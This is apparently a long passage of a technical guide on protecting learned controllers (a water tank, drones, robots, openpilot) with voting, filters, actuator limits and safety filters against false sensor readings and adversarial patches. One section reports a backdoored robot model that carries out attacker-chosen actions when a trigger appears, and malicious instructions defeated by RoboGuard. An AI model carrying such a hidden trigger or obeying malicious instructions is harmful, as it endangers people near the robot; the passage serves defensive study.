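Each "max" is one neuron that outputs zero until the shortfall passes its threshold. The command is 5 L/s for any shortfall up to 3.0 cm and 11 L/s for any above 3.6 cm. Between 3.0 and 3.6 cm, every millimetre adds 1 L/s, so L is 1,000, ten times the value for the written controller. An engineer who tried shortfalls of 0, 5 and 10 cm would see commands of 5, 11 and 11 L/s and could easily miss how narrow the step is.

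For a large network, calculating L exactly usually takes too long. A common shortcut finds a limit for each layer of neurons and multiplies the limits together. On the small network the shortcut gives 2,000, twice the true value, because it doesn't account for the two neurons cancelling once both are active. If each layer of a ten-layer network doubled the overestimate, the result would be about 1,000 times too large. A network with a true L of 100 would then have a proven limit of about 100,000, which would allow a 1 mm error to change the command by 100 L/s. The valve can pass only 12 L/s, so the proof guarantees nothing beyond the valve's own limit.

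Even an exact L gives the network's sensitivity only at its most sensitive point. A 1 cm error doesn't change the small network's command when the water is at 1.0 m, but at a shortfall of 3.3 cm, an error of 3 mm either way can put the command anywhere between 5 and 11 L/s. A range of commands calculated around the present reading is therefore more useful than one number for all readings.

Small, bounded changes to sensor readings can make a controller break the safety limits it was trained to respect, as Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*. Training controllers against attacks gave inconsistent protection, but a training method that discourages large reactions to small changes in the readings reduced the harm.

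### What voting, filters and limits still guarantee

Mid-value selection works on the readings before they reach the controller, so its guarantee about the input is the same whether the controller is a network or a formula. With one false channel on the tank, the selected reading stays within 2 cm of the true level. However, a 2 cm error changes the written controller's immediate command by 2 L/s, while it can change the small network's by 6 L/s.

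Filters have the same gap. They remove spikes for any controller, but a lasting error of a few millimetres on every channel looks like an ordinary water reading and passes through all of them. Such an error would hardly change the written law's command, but the designer can't assume that a network will respond to a harmless-looking reading with a harmless command.

Actuator limits apply to the controller's output, so they work the same however sensitive the controller is. If the small network's command jumps by 6 L/s, the rate limit of 0.1 L/s per second spreads the jump over a minute. The driver-assistance system openpilot likewise enforces steering limits in firmware outside the learned model.

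According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a conservative speed limit on a robot that works beside people guarantees that it stays within the safety thresholds in every kind of contact, but greatly reduces its performance. A blow to the face does more harm than the same blow to the chest, so the robot could move faster when it could hit only the chest. But the limit would then depend on sensors that locate the person, and a false reading could raise it. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) warns that overcautious limits can rule out useful contact, and that a guarantee about force is only as reliable as the models of contact and injury behind it.

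### Camera images have no middle value

Many learned controllers are used because they can take camera input, but voting is much less effective with cameras. Three cameras side by side take different pictures, so taking the middle brightness of each pixel would blend the views instead of picking a good one.

A designer can have software calculate a number, such as the distance to the car ahead, separately from each of three cameras and then vote on the results. This protects against a dirty lens or a broken camera. But if the same network processes all three pictures, an object that misleads it through one camera may mislead it through all of them. This is a common-cause failure, and it makes a distance measured by radar a better third vote than one from another camera.

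*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, reports that a small printed-style patch in the camera's view reduced the success of some robot models by up to 100% in simulated tasks, and that such patches have also worked in physical settings. Another type of patch exploits image features that different robot models share, so a second model built on the same image-processing network may not be an independent channel. Range checks let a patch through when all its pixels have normal values, and a median over time won't remove it if it stays in view.

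Large errors can occur without an attacker. In one simulated test that Gao and colleagues cite, changes to the camera's position and angle cut a robot model's success rate from 95.3% to 16.8%. Retraining the image-processing part on altered pictures helps, but mainly against the kind of alteration it was retrained on. A designer who relies on cameras should expect more of the protection to come from the layers after the controller.

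### Train the network with the safeguards in place

Adding filters and limits after training changes the plant that the network learned to control. If the training simulator delivers level readings without delay, the network might learn to react about as strongly as the tank's original written controller, and the delay from the filters would then bring the loop close to oscillating. If the simulator included the filters, the swings would appear during training, and the training procedure could correct for them.

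The flow cap needs the same treatment. A network trained with a 12 L/s valve has never commanded 12 L/s and received 8.5. If the network keeps a memory of past readings, that memory can drift to values that never occurred in training, much as the written controller's running total winds up. As with the written controller, the limiter should report the flow it has allowed.

Training should also include the safeguards' rarer actions, such as holding an old reading for 65 s, latching out a channel or shutting the inlet. Otherwise the network is first exposed to them in the real plant, just when something else has gone wrong.

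If the limiter makes extreme commands harmless during training, however, the network may learn to give them all the time. Gao and colleagues recommend attributing violations separately to the learned policy and to the safeguards that intervene. For the tank, this means recording how often the limiter changes a command, and penalising the difference between requested and allowed flow during training. One simulated run with the limiter switched off would show how much the network relies on it.

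None of this belongs in the calculation of the bound, which has to hold for a network that learned nothing.

### Safety filters and the state they need

A fixed cap restricts the valve even when the tank is nearly empty, whereas a safety filter restricts it only when the tank is close to an unsafe state, and changes each command as little as it can.

For the tank, the filter could allow the gap between the water and 1.7 m to shrink by no more than 1% each second. From the equation for the tank, the highest permitted inflow at level h is

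5h + 20 × (1.7 − h) litres a second

This limit exceeds the valve's maximum of 12 L/s until the water reaches 1.47 m, then falls to 10 L/s at 1.6 m and 8.5 L/s at 1.7 m. The controller can therefore fill the tank from empty to 1.0 m as quickly as it could with an unrestricted valve.

All of this depends on the level reading. If every channel sticks at 1.0 m, the filter permits 12 L/s indefinitely and the tank overflows, which the fixed cap would have prevented.

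If the error has a known maximum, the filter can allow for it. For example, if the reading is never more than 0.3 m too low, the filter can add 0.3 m to every reading. The controller can still use the full 12 L/s at a reading of 1.0 m, so the precaution doesn't limit it in normal operation.

Gao and colleagues list further conditions: a recent state estimate, a safe alternative command, and a fallback if the filter's calculation fails. They also propose an expiry time for each batch of commands, after which the robot withholds them unless a new check approves them. A filter that shares a processor, a power supply or a state estimate with the learned controller can fail along with it.

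### A command that is safe for every plausible state

An attacker's false readings may exceed any assumed maximum error. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) limits only the number of corrupted sensors. The attacker knows the whole system, including the defence, and can make up to s of the p sensors report any value, but cannot change which sensors are corrupted.

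When the fewer-than-half condition for recovering the state fails, several states may fit the readings. Their method keeps all of them:

1. Choose p − s of the sensors and suppose that these are true.
2. Find every state whose past and present would have produced exactly those readings, given the commands sent.
3. Repeat this for every other choice of p − s sensors, and collect all the states found.
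4. Pick a command that is safe for every state in the collection.

The true state is always in the collection, because at least one choice contains only uncorrupted sensors. In the last step, the filter considers the commands that are safe for all plausible states and picks the one closest to the controller's original command. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) describes this step most clearly.

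Suppose the tank has two level channels and one may be false. After the valve has been fully open for a minute, one channel still reads 1.00 m and the other has risen from 1.00 to 1.20 m. A minute of full flow has to raise the water, so 1.20 m is the only plausible level. A careful attacker would avoid detection by making the false reading rise as the equation predicts. If the channels show 1.0 and 1.6 m and both histories fit the equation, the filter would allow 12 L/s for the lower level but only 10 L/s for the higher. It therefore passes at most 10 L/s, which keeps the tank safe whichever reading is correct.

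Sometimes no single command is safe in every state the readings allow. If one reading puts a car at the left edge of its lane and another puts it at the right edge, the two states may require opposite steering. Tan and colleagues therefore give conditions to check before the plant is built. The main one is that any p − 2s of the sensors must be enough to determine the quantities that safety depends on, even if they cannot determine everything else.

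For example, suppose a vehicle has two satellite-navigation receivers and two speed sensors, and one of the four may be false. If the receivers disagree by a steady 100 m, the readings are not enough to determine which position is right. But any two of the four sensors are enough to calculate the vehicle's speed, because speed can also be calculated from the change in a receiver's position over time. A filter can therefore guarantee that the vehicle stays within a speed limit even while its position is uncertain.

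The number of combinations grows quickly. With 20 sensors, six of which may be false, there are 38,760 to check at every control step. The 2025 method avoids listing the states by calculating a cautious limit on the safety condition directly from past readings and commands. It is faster but may restrict the controller more than necessary.

These two papers also assume that the plant follows a known linear rule exactly. If debris narrowed the tank's outlet, a channel with correct readings could fail the consistency check. In *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to nonlinear plants and test it on a simulated vehicle. They had already flown an earlier version on a quadrotor drone.

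These filters have no learned parts, so the designer can put them behind any controller. They need some sensors that read correctly, so an attacker who gains access to every level channel on the tank can still defeat them. To cover that attack in the specification, the designer needs the cap or the separate switch.

### GUARDIAN: a fixed filter behind a learned estimator

In a system with cameras, the state estimate itself often comes from a network. Rober, Rose and How (2026) designed *GUARDIAN* for this case. The attacker can change every value in the image, but by no more than a known maximum. The filter works in four steps:

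1. Verification software takes the image that arrived and calculates the range of states that the network could report for any image within the permitted change.
2. The filter widens this range by the network's ordinary error, which engineers measure after training.
3. It checks the controller's command against every state in the range and the worst expected disturbance. For this it uses a table, calculated in advance, of the states from which the plant can still stay safe.
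4. If the command could be unsafe for any of these states, the filter replaces it with the one that has the best worst case.

Only the estimator is learned. The verification, the table and the replacement rule are fixed calculations, and in the main test the controller was a one-line formula.

That test simulated an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s, with a network that estimated its position from images of 8 by 16 pixels. The aircraft had to stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline. The attack could change each pixel by at most 0.021, about 2% if brightness runs from 0 to 1. This steered the unprotected aircraft off the runway. The filter kept the aircraft on the runway, both in that case and in 100,000 simulated paths that started from other states in the initial range. At one point the calculated range of possible states extended past the runway's edge, and the filter steered fully to the right,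 which moved every possible state towards safety. Each step took about 0.03 s to calculate, within the 0.1 s between commands.

Another test shows why the range matters more than a single worst-case error. In a simple system that must stay between −1 and 1, a measurement error of 0.1 can shift the estimate by about 0.4 near the lower limit but only 0.02 near the upper one. A filter that used a single maximum error kept the system equally far from both limits. GUARDIAN let the system approach the upper limit but kept it farther from the lower one. A competing filter that adjusted how conservative it was let the system cross the lower limit.

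The guarantee holds only if the designer knows the largest change an attacker can make, and a printed patch can change the pixels it covers by far more than 2%. Allowing for that would make the range of possible states so wide that there might be no command that is safe for all of them. The table computed in advance also grows exponentially with the number of state variables, the proof covers one command at a time, and all the tests were simulations. Rober and colleagues have still shown that a learned component can be part of a system with a provable guarantee, provided that a fixed part of the system accounts for how wrong that component's output could be.

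### Defences that are themselves learned

Other researchers train the controller to cope with attacks. ARMOR, by Dash and colleagues, does this for drones in two stages. First, in a simulator, an encoder (a network that condenses the drone's state into a few numbers) receives the sensor readings and the details of the attack, such as which sensor's readings are false and by how much. A controller learns to fly from the encoder's output. Then a second encoder learns to produce nearly the same output from the recent history of readings alone. The drone uses this second encoder.

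ARMOR completed about 88% of its missions and never crashed under simulated attacks on five kinds of sensor, one at a time. When the false readings grew gradually, it completed 81%, again without a crash. It did worse against attacks missing from its training. A version trained only on false satellite positions completed 60% of missions when the gyroscope readings were false. When the accelerometer readings were false as well, it completed 50% and crashed in 10%.

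*ASGARD*, by Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026), protects against an attacker who alters the controller's output commands but not the sensor readings. A small network called the monitor sits between the controller and the motors, where a rate limit or an authority limit would normally go, and tries to restore the intended command. The encoder, controller and monitor are all learned.

| Simulated attack | Learned controller alone | ARMOR | ASGARD |
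|---|---|---|---|
| One of four commands altered | 40% completed, 47% crashed | 50% completed, 36% crashed | 95% completed, none crashed |
| All four commands altered | None completed, all crashed | None completed, all crashed | 67% completed, 10% crashed |

ARMOR never crashed under the sensor attacks it had trained for, but it crashed in more than a third of missions when an attacker altered a single command. ASGARD does not cover false sensor readings. When trained only on attacks on the pitch command, it completed 77% of missions under attacks on the other three commands.

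Salehi and Pattabiraman argue that hardware interlocks catch only catastrophic failures and miss small biases that build up. They have a point, because an actuator limit alone cannot bound how far a nearly undamped drone drifts. But success rates do not establish a bound either. A hundred missions without a crash would still be compatible with a crash rate of about 3%, and an attacker can search for cases that the tests missed. Training also penalizes abrupt commands in both learned systems, but that is no substitute for a rate limit.

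| Defence | Learned parts | What the attacker may change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter by Tan and colleagues | None | A limited number of sensors, by any amount | Proof, if the plant model is right |
| GUARDIAN | State estimator | Every sensor value, by a known maximum | Proof, if the maximum and the plant model are right |
| ARMOR | Encoder and controller | Sensor readings | Success rates in simulation |
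| ASGARD | Encoder, controller and monitor | Commands | Success rates in simulation |

A learned defence can help a drone finish more missions, which an actuator limit will not do. The fixed limits should constrain the learned defence as well as the controller.

### Cooling Google's data centres

A well-known industrial system followed this pattern. In August 2018 Google and its sister company DeepMind announced that a learned system was directly controlling the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, software in the cloud collected readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different settings would affect energy use. The software discarded settings whose predicted effects were too uncertain and checked the rest against safety limits set by the operators.

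The data centre's local control system then checked the chosen settings again, against its own limits, before applying them. Operators could leave the learned mode at any time and return the plant to its ordinary written rules. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%, even though it had restricted the system to a narrower range than the equipment allowed.

The local check matters most here because it still works if the cloud software fails or sends a bad command. It is also easy to fit in, since a cooling plant changes slowly and a five-minute cycle leaves time for checking. These were the arrangements in 2018, and Google may have changed them since. Like any check on settings, they could let through a setting that was within every limit but wrong for the building because a temperature reading was false.

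### Harm within the limits

Gao and colleagues note that a robot can obey every limit on force and speed and still carry a cup to a place an attacker chose. The survey also cites tests in which attackers had tampered with a robot model's training. When a trigger appeared, the model carried out a long sequence of actions the attacker had specified, with an average success rate of 58.4% across simulated and real robots. Normal testing may never reveal such tampering, because the model can behave properly until the trigger appears.

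The tank has the same problem. If every level channel reads 0.3 m too low, the water settles at 1.3 m, which is below the switch, and the inflow is 6.5 L/s, which is below the cap. Nothing overflows and no safeguard acts, but the tank passes 1.5 L/s more than it should, which wastes about 130,000 litres of water a day.

Additional physical limits can prevent or reduce some of these harms. The 5.5 L/s refill pipe described earlier would reduce the waste to about 43,000 litres a day. For the robot, a barrier can keep the arm away from the stove, and a lock can keep dangerous chemicals out of its reach. Such limits work only for harms that somebody has thought of and can describe as a place, a quantity or a force.

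A safeguard has to check the robot's plan when the harm depends on meaning. Gao and colleagues describe RoboGuard, which compares a robot's plan with safety rules before the robot carries it out. In tests with malicious instructions, it reduced the share of successful attacks from 92.3% to 2.3%, and to between 2.5% and 5.2% when the attackers adapted to it. But RoboGuard uses a language model to apply its rules to the scene, so part of the guard is learned. It also needs an accurate description of the scene, and it doesn't protect against a patch that alters the robot's movements without changing the plan.

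Authentication blocks another kind of attack by using signatures to show that a command or reading came from the right device, and trusted timestamps to show that it is recent. It cannot show that a reading is true, because a sensor whose input an attacker has manipulated will still sign the false reading. A second survey with the same short title, *Physical AI* (2026), concludes that independent physical constraints add a boundary but do not replace protection against unauthorised control.

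A designer can add a check at the destination for actions that nobody can undo. A tag reader on the right shelf could confirm that the cup has arrived, or a person could approve the delivery before the robot lets go. The attacker can still cause anything else that the limits permit, so the designer should find the worst permitted outcome and decide whether the owner could accept it. If the cup might hold acid, the designer should tighten the limits or keep acid away from the robot.

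## Judge the safeguards by tests on a learned driver-assistance system

Openpilot is open-source software from comma.ai that steers, accelerates and brakes a car while the driver watches the road. It keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, and it works on more than 300 car models. A neural network interprets the camera images, and separate firmware checks the resulting commands against fixed limits. Because the code is public, researchers can feed openpilot false values in a simulator and see how many accidents each safeguard prevents.

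### The network and the firmware

The network estimates the positions of the lane lines and the car ahead, and openpilot turns these estimates into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. The commands pass through panda, a small device with its own processor that connects openpilot to the car's internal network. Panda accepts them only after the driver has switched on cruise control, and blocks them as soon as the driver brakes or cancels it.

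*Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a post on comma's blog, claims that openpilot's functional safety does not depend on the neural network. Users may change the network, provided they leave panda and the driver-monitoring code alone. The claim holds for what the firmware is meant to guarantee. Comma's documentation page *Safety* lists two requirements: the driver can always retake control immediately, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely. Neither requirement rules out a collision. The page also says an alert driver is necessary but not sufficient for safety.

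The blog post adds that doing nothing is always a safe option in a system that a driver supervises. Panda depends on this because it can only block a command, not supply a better one. But if a car at 30 m/s stops steering on a bend with a radius of 500 m, it is 1 m off its line after just over a second, so doing nothing is safe there only if the driver takes over almost at once.

*Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues, 2022) gives openpilot's limits as 2 m/s² for acceleration and 3.5 m/s² for braking. The driver can also easily overpower openpilot's steering, with less than 3 N·m of extra torque. The limits vary between makes. Openpilot's code for Toyota cars requests at most 1.5 m/s² of acceleration, and its code for General Motors cars allows 4 m/s² of braking to leave a margin on downhill slopes.

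For steering, the documentation states the limit as a time: 0.9 s of maximum actuation moves the car 1 m sideways.

### How far the car can move before the driver reacts

By the formula ½at², moving 1 m in 0.9 s requires a constant sideways acceleration of

a = 2 × 1 / 0.9² = 2.5 m/s²

Researchers commonly assume that a driver takes 2.5 s to notice a problem and respond. At the same acceleration, the car is by then

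1 × (2.5 / 0.9)² = 7.7 m

off its line, or about two lanes away. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane reaches the lane line after only 0.85 s. After 2.5 s it is also moving sideways at 6.2 m/s, so even if the driver steers back just as hard, it travels another 7.7 m before the sideways movement stops. The limit helps only if something intervenes much sooner.

This is an illustration, not a prediction for a particular car. It assumes a straight road, full steering from the first moment, and a driver who does nothing for 2.5 s. In practice the steering takes time to build up. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems*, the lane-keeping standard that comma follows, limits sideways acceleration to 3 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. A car at those limits takes 1.1 s to move 1 m sideways, but it would still be 7.3 m off its line after 2.5 s. A driver whose hands are on the wheel could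 feel it turn and stop it earlier.

A much lower limit would give a driver who is slow to react enough time, but the car could not follow ordinary roads. Keeping the movement to 1 m in 2.5 s would require a limit of 0.32 m/s². At 30 m/s, a car with that limit on all sideways acceleration could not follow a bend with a radius of less than 2.8 km. With a limit of 2.5 m/s², it can follow a bend with a radius of about 360 m. A car's sideways position has no damping, so any limit that still lets it steer gives the driver more time but does not stop the car from drifting.

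The acceleration limit gives the driver more time. In the earlier example, false readings made a car accelerate at 2 m/s² towards another car 25 m ahead. After 2.5 s, the gap has shrunk by 6.3 m. If the driver then brakes at 6 m/s², it shrinks by another 2.1 m before the speeds match, leaving nearly 17 m.

### Harmful commands that stay within the limits

Zhou and colleagues tested what the limits permit by changing openpilot's commands in a simulator, where a car travelling at 97 km/h approached a slower one. The changed commands stayed within the limits and came when the car was already close to danger.

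Of 1,440 runs, 83.4% led to a hazard, such as leaving the lane or following too closely, and 44.5% ended in a collision. Openpilot gave a warning in only four runs. Steering to the right caused a hazard in all 240 runs, after an average of 1.4 s. Acceleration alone took about 5 s to cause a hazard, so steering leaves the driver far less time, as the calculation above also showed.

The simulated driver prevented only one hazard in the whole test, but this is weak evidence of how real drivers would perform. It responded only to openpilot's warnings, to a speed more than 10% above the cruising speed, and to commands that exceeded the limits, so it almost never responded to commands within the limits, however dangerous they were. A real driver would have a fair chance of noticing the car accelerate towards another for 5 s.

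In a second set of runs, the commands were slightly stronger, with acceleration of up to 2.4 m/s². The simulated driver prevented 200 of the 240 hazards caused by acceleration, but the driver's braking led to 160 new hazards, for example by stopping the car in a traffic lane.

Panda was not running in these simulations, so Zhou and colleagues used its limits only as a rule for choosing the commands. The 83.4% figure applies to an attacker who can choose both the command and its timing, not to an ordinary sensor fault.

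### A test with false distances and false steering

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, compared several safeguards in the same traffic situations. They ran openpilot 0.9.7 in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. The car travelled at 80 km/h and approached a slower one from 60 or 230 m away, in six scenarios:

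1. The car ahead holds a steady 48 km/h.
2. It speeds up from 48 to 64 km/h.
3. It slows down from 64 to 48 km/h.
4. It brakes suddenly to a stop.
5. Another car cuts in from the next lane.
6. The nearer of two cars ahead changes lane, leaving the farther one in front.

The team changed the network's outputs directly, by amounts reported in earlier studies of misleading patches, instead of putting such patches in front of the simulated camera. One change made the car ahead seem 10 to 38 m farther away than it was, with the largest error at the shortest range. Another altered the planned curve of the car's path by 3%. A third set of runs combined the two. Each combination of fault, scenario and starting distance ran ten times, giving 360 runs for most sets of safeguards, or 120 for each type of fault.

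The safeguards were:

- **Command limits.** Panda does not run in the simulator, so the team wrote a copy of its check, which blocked acceleration above 2 m/s² and braking above 3.5 m/s². The paper gives no figure for a steering limit.
- **Emergency braking.** This was either off, fed by the corrupted distance, or fed by an independent sensor.
- **A driver.** The simulated driver braked or steered 2.5 s after a warning or a visible problem, such as unexpected acceleration or a car less than 0.5 m from the lane line.

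When safeguards disagreed, emergency braking took priority over everything else.

Even with correct values, Openpilot had accidents in 12 of 120 runs, ten of them when the car ahead braked to a stop. With the false values and no safeguards, every run ended in an accident. The table gives the share of runs in which the safeguards prevented an accident.

| Safeguards in use | False distance | False steering | Both |
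|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver and command limits | 45.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| Emergency braking on corrupted data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| Emergency braking on an independent sensor | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Driver, command limits and emergency braking on corrupted data | 50.8% | 47.3% | 50.0% |
| Driver, command limits and emergency braking on an independent sensor | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
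| Learned defence | 32.5% | 40.0% | 23.1% |

The first figure may be too low. The outcomes that Chen and colleagues list for a driver facing false distances add up to only 92%, and the accident rate they report would mean that 48% of runs had no accident.

### The command limits on their own

The study never tested the command limits without a driver, so their effect can only be estimated by comparing the first two rows of the table. For false distances, adding the limits raised the rate from 40% to 45%, a difference of six runs in 120. For false steering, adding them lowered the rate by three runs. Differences this small could be due to chance, and the first difference disappears if the driver's true rate was 48%.

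With both faults together, the rate fell from 69.2% to 38.3%, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Nearly all the extra accidents were lane departures or collisions with cars alongside, which rose from 22.5% to 54.2% of runs.

Chen and colleagues attribute the lower rates for combined safeguards to emergency braking, which overrides the driver. This can be a problem when the driver needs to steer, because the system only brakes. But it cannot explain the whole drop, because the rate was already down to 38.3% with emergency braking switched off, and switching it on raised the rate to about 50%.

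The paper gives no other explanation. One possibility is that the simulated check also restricted the driver's own steering, which panda cannot do in a real car because the driver turns the wheel directly. Running the limits alone, and then logging every driver command the check altered, would help settle this.

These results don't show that panda's limits are useless. The limits are meant to keep the car from swerving or accelerating too sharply for the driver to react in time, and testing that would require a network that commands such movements. A 3% change in the planned curve may seldom reach the limits.

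### Drivers who react sooner or later

Chen and colleagues repeated the driver-only runs with other reaction times. The table lists their results for false steering next to the distance a car could move sideways at openpilot's stated limit.

| Reaction time | Sideways distance at the limit | Accidents prevented with false steering |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 1.2 m | 77.5% |
| 1.5 s | 2.8 m | 55.8% |
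| 2.0 s | 4.9 m | 58.1% |
| 2.5 s | 7.7 m | 48.3% |
| 3.0 s | 11.1 m | 52.5% |
| 3.5 s | 15.1 m | 40.0% |

A quick driver prevents many more accidents, but even the slowest prevents 40% of them. If the car had drifted as fast as the limit allows, it would have been 15 m off its line by the time the slowest driver reacted, so in many runs it must have drifted more slowly. The prevention rates apply only to the errors that the team injected, and a larger steering error could leave the same driver much less time.

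For false distances, the rate was 53 to 55% with reaction times of up to 2 s and 40 to 43% with longer ones. Faster reactions help less here, perhaps because a false distance can delay the collision warning, so the driver starts reacting later.

The simulated driver also took the same time to react in every run of a set, never looked away and followed fixed rules. Real reaction times vary. A person who has watched openpilot drive well for an hour may take longer than 2.5 s, and someone already holding the wheel may take less. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their driver model may not represent behaviour in an emergency.

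The steering tests also favoured the driver because the injected error changed the planned path but not the measured positions of the lane lines, so the lane-departure warning still had correct data. A real patch on the road may affect both the path and the measurements. Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, found that openpilot's confidence in the lane lines dropped sharply as the car approached such a patch. If the warning relies on those lines, it may come late or not at all.

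### Emergency braking needs its own sensor

In the study's clearest result, emergency braking prevented every accident caused by false distances when it used an independent sensor, but 19.2% of them when it used the corrupted data. The independent version succeeded even when the car ahead braked to a stop, a situation in which openpilot often crashed without any false values.

The reason is that the system brakes based on the time to collision, which it calculates by dividing the gap by the closing speed. At a speed of V metres per second, it starts braking when this time falls below V/3.8 seconds and brakes fully when it falls below V/9.8 seconds.

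Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and closing at 5 m/s on another car 10 m ahead. The time to collision is 2 s, just below the 2.04 s limit for full braking. If the distance reading is 38 m too high, the calculated time to collision is 48/5 = 9.6 s. Braking would start only below 5.3 s, so this common-cause failure leaves the brakes off.

With false steering, the two versions performed almost equally, at 40.0% and 40.8%. The distance reading was correct in those runs, so the braking system had good data in both versions. It prevented some lane departures because the car was also accelerating towards another car ahead, and the brakes stopped it before it left the lane. This kind of emergency braking can't help when there is no car ahead.

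The independent sensor did less well in an earlier series of simulations. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, corrupted the camera images reaching an older version of openpilot, 0.8.9. Without safeguards, the attack caused a forward collision in all 1,000 runs. The table gives the attack's success rate with a simulated driver and a copy of panda's checks in place.

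| Emergency braking | Attack success, corrupted images | Attack success, altered commands |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 82.6% | 81.9% |
| On, sharing openpilot's camera | 82.6% | 20.3% |
| On, with its own camera | 48.7% | Not tested |

The last column comes from runs in which Zhou and colleagues altered openpilot's commands but not the images. Emergency braking on the shared camera worked well in those runs because the camera images were still correct, but it made no difference when the images were false. A designer who tests emergency braking only against bad commands could therefore conclude that a shared camera is good enough.

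Emergency braking with its own camera activated in every run but still failed to prevent 48.7% of the collisions. The attack changed the car's speed gradually, which delayed the braking until too little time remained. Chen and colleagues used errors that depended only on distance, and their car approached at 80 km/h instead of 97. Their 100% result applies to those errors and speeds, and the 48.7% is a better guide to what an attacker who adapts to the situation could achieve.

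A real car with openpilot may or may not have independent braking. Comma's *What is openpilot?* states that openpilot preserves the car's existing safety features, including automatic emergency braking, but Chen and colleagues note that some cars switch their emergency braking off when driver assistance is active. A copy of the description of *opendbc*, the software that connects openpilot to each make of car, lists automatic emergency braking as a longer-term goal, which suggests that comma has not yet supplied its own. A reviewer should check which sensors the model's automatic braking uses and whether that braking stays active while openpilot is driving.

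### Two learned defences

Chen and colleagues also trained a small neural network as a defence. It received the car's speed, the distance to the car ahead, the lane positions and recent commands. It took control when its commands differed enough from openpilot's for long enough. The team gave it correct data from an independent source, so it had the same advantage as the better emergency braking.

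It cut forward collisions caused by false distances from 82.5% of runs to 1.7%. But lane departures and side collisions rose from 17.5% to 65.8%, because the network was poor at keeping the car in its lane. Overall, it prevented 32.5% of accidents, while emergency braking with correct data prevented them all. For false steering, each prevented about 40%.

This comparison favours simple emergency braking over a basic network, but it doesn't rule out better learned defences. The team built the network as a baseline and trained it only on fault-free driving. The network's task was also harder, because it had to steer as well as brake. The result does show that a defence that takes over all the controls can cause kinds of accidents that the original fault did not. Emergency braking avoids this risk.

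Jiao and colleagues tried a more limited intervention. When openpilot's confidence dropped, a second network estimated how uncertain the lane positions were. The path planner then relied less on the original path, and the controller applied stricter limits and adjusted the car's speed. In tests on recorded data and in a simulator, these changes reduced the car's sideways deviation by 55 to 90%.

A 90% reduction would cut a 2 m error to 20 cm, but a 55% reduction would cut it only to 90 cm, enough to bring a car in the middle of its lane to the lane line. The method also depends on the network's confidence falling when its output is wrong. If confidence stays high despite an error, openpilot keeps using the original path.

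### From the simulator to the road

All the accident rates come from simulations with injected errors. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) argues for changing the perception output directly, because different kinds of interference can produce similar errors there, such as a false object, a missed object or a misplaced object. A single test can then cover several causes, and the tester does not need a model of each sensor.

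But a test that injects an error starts after the interference has already worked. Chen and colleagues point out that only some patches mislead the network and cause unsafe driving. The 100% accident rate without safeguards therefore applies only once the error has occurred, and the chance that a car passing a patch will crash is lower by an unknown amount.

Some evidence suggests that errors of this size can occur on the road. Zhou and colleagues ran openpilot on a real Lexus and fed corrupted images to its network. The estimated distance to the car ahead rose by an average of 16.2 m in a car park and 15.3 m in driving tests. Both figures are within the range that Chen and colleagues injected. In the driving tests, a duplicate network processed the corrupted images while the original received correct ones, so these tests measured the distance error but not how the car would have responded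 to it.

With the driver, the command limits and emergency braking on corrupted data all active, halving the road's friction made little difference, but cutting it by 75%, roughly as on ice, reduced the prevention rate for false steering from 47.3% to 18.3%. The simulator could not vary the light without disrupting openpilot's normal driving, so the study did not test the effects of darkness and glare.

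Openpilot has also changed since these tests. Comma's announcement of *openpilot 0.11* describes a driving model trained entirely in a simulator that is a neural network. The newer model may handle false images better or worse, and we can't tell which from the rates for 0.8.9 and 0.9.7. The sideways-movement calculation is less affected because it depends on the steering limit and the driver's reaction time. It needs revising only if comma changes that limit or a car implements it differently.

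*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) uses a test design that would suit the newer version. LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses. The study runs each driving scenario once with normal perception, once with false objects or distances, and once with the same errors plus three simple safeguards: a persistence delay before emergency braking, a rate limit on braking commands, and a lower speed when perception becomes unstable. Keeping the scenarios identical separates the effect of the safeguards from the effect of the traffic. For openpilot, the design would need a fourth condition, with panda's real firmware as the only safeguard.

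## Test the installed protection and re-check it after changes

The openpilot studies used copies of panda's checks, so they could not have found a fault in the firmware that runs in real cars. The tank's bounds are also untested until someone tests the installed equipment. They depend on the valve passing no more than 8.5 L/s, the switch tripping no higher than 1.42 m, and each sensor having its own wiring. A technician can check all three with water, a signal source and a stopwatch.

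### Measure the tank first

Every bound depends on how fast the tank drains, so the technician measures this first. With the inlet shut, the water takes 53 s to fall from 1.6 to 1.4 m if the outflow is proportional to the level, and 65 s if it is proportional to the square root of the level. A longer time suggests that something has narrowed the outlet. The technician also measures the flow through the fully open valve at the highest supply pressure, and the time the valve takes to close. The designer then recalculates the bounds from these measurements. The figures below assume that the outflow is proportional to the level.

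### Inject false readings in order

Testing should begin away from the real tank. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, recommends starting on equipment built for testing, then moving to realistic setups with real hardware. For the tank, a realistic setup would connect the real selector, controller and limiter to a computer that simulates the water.

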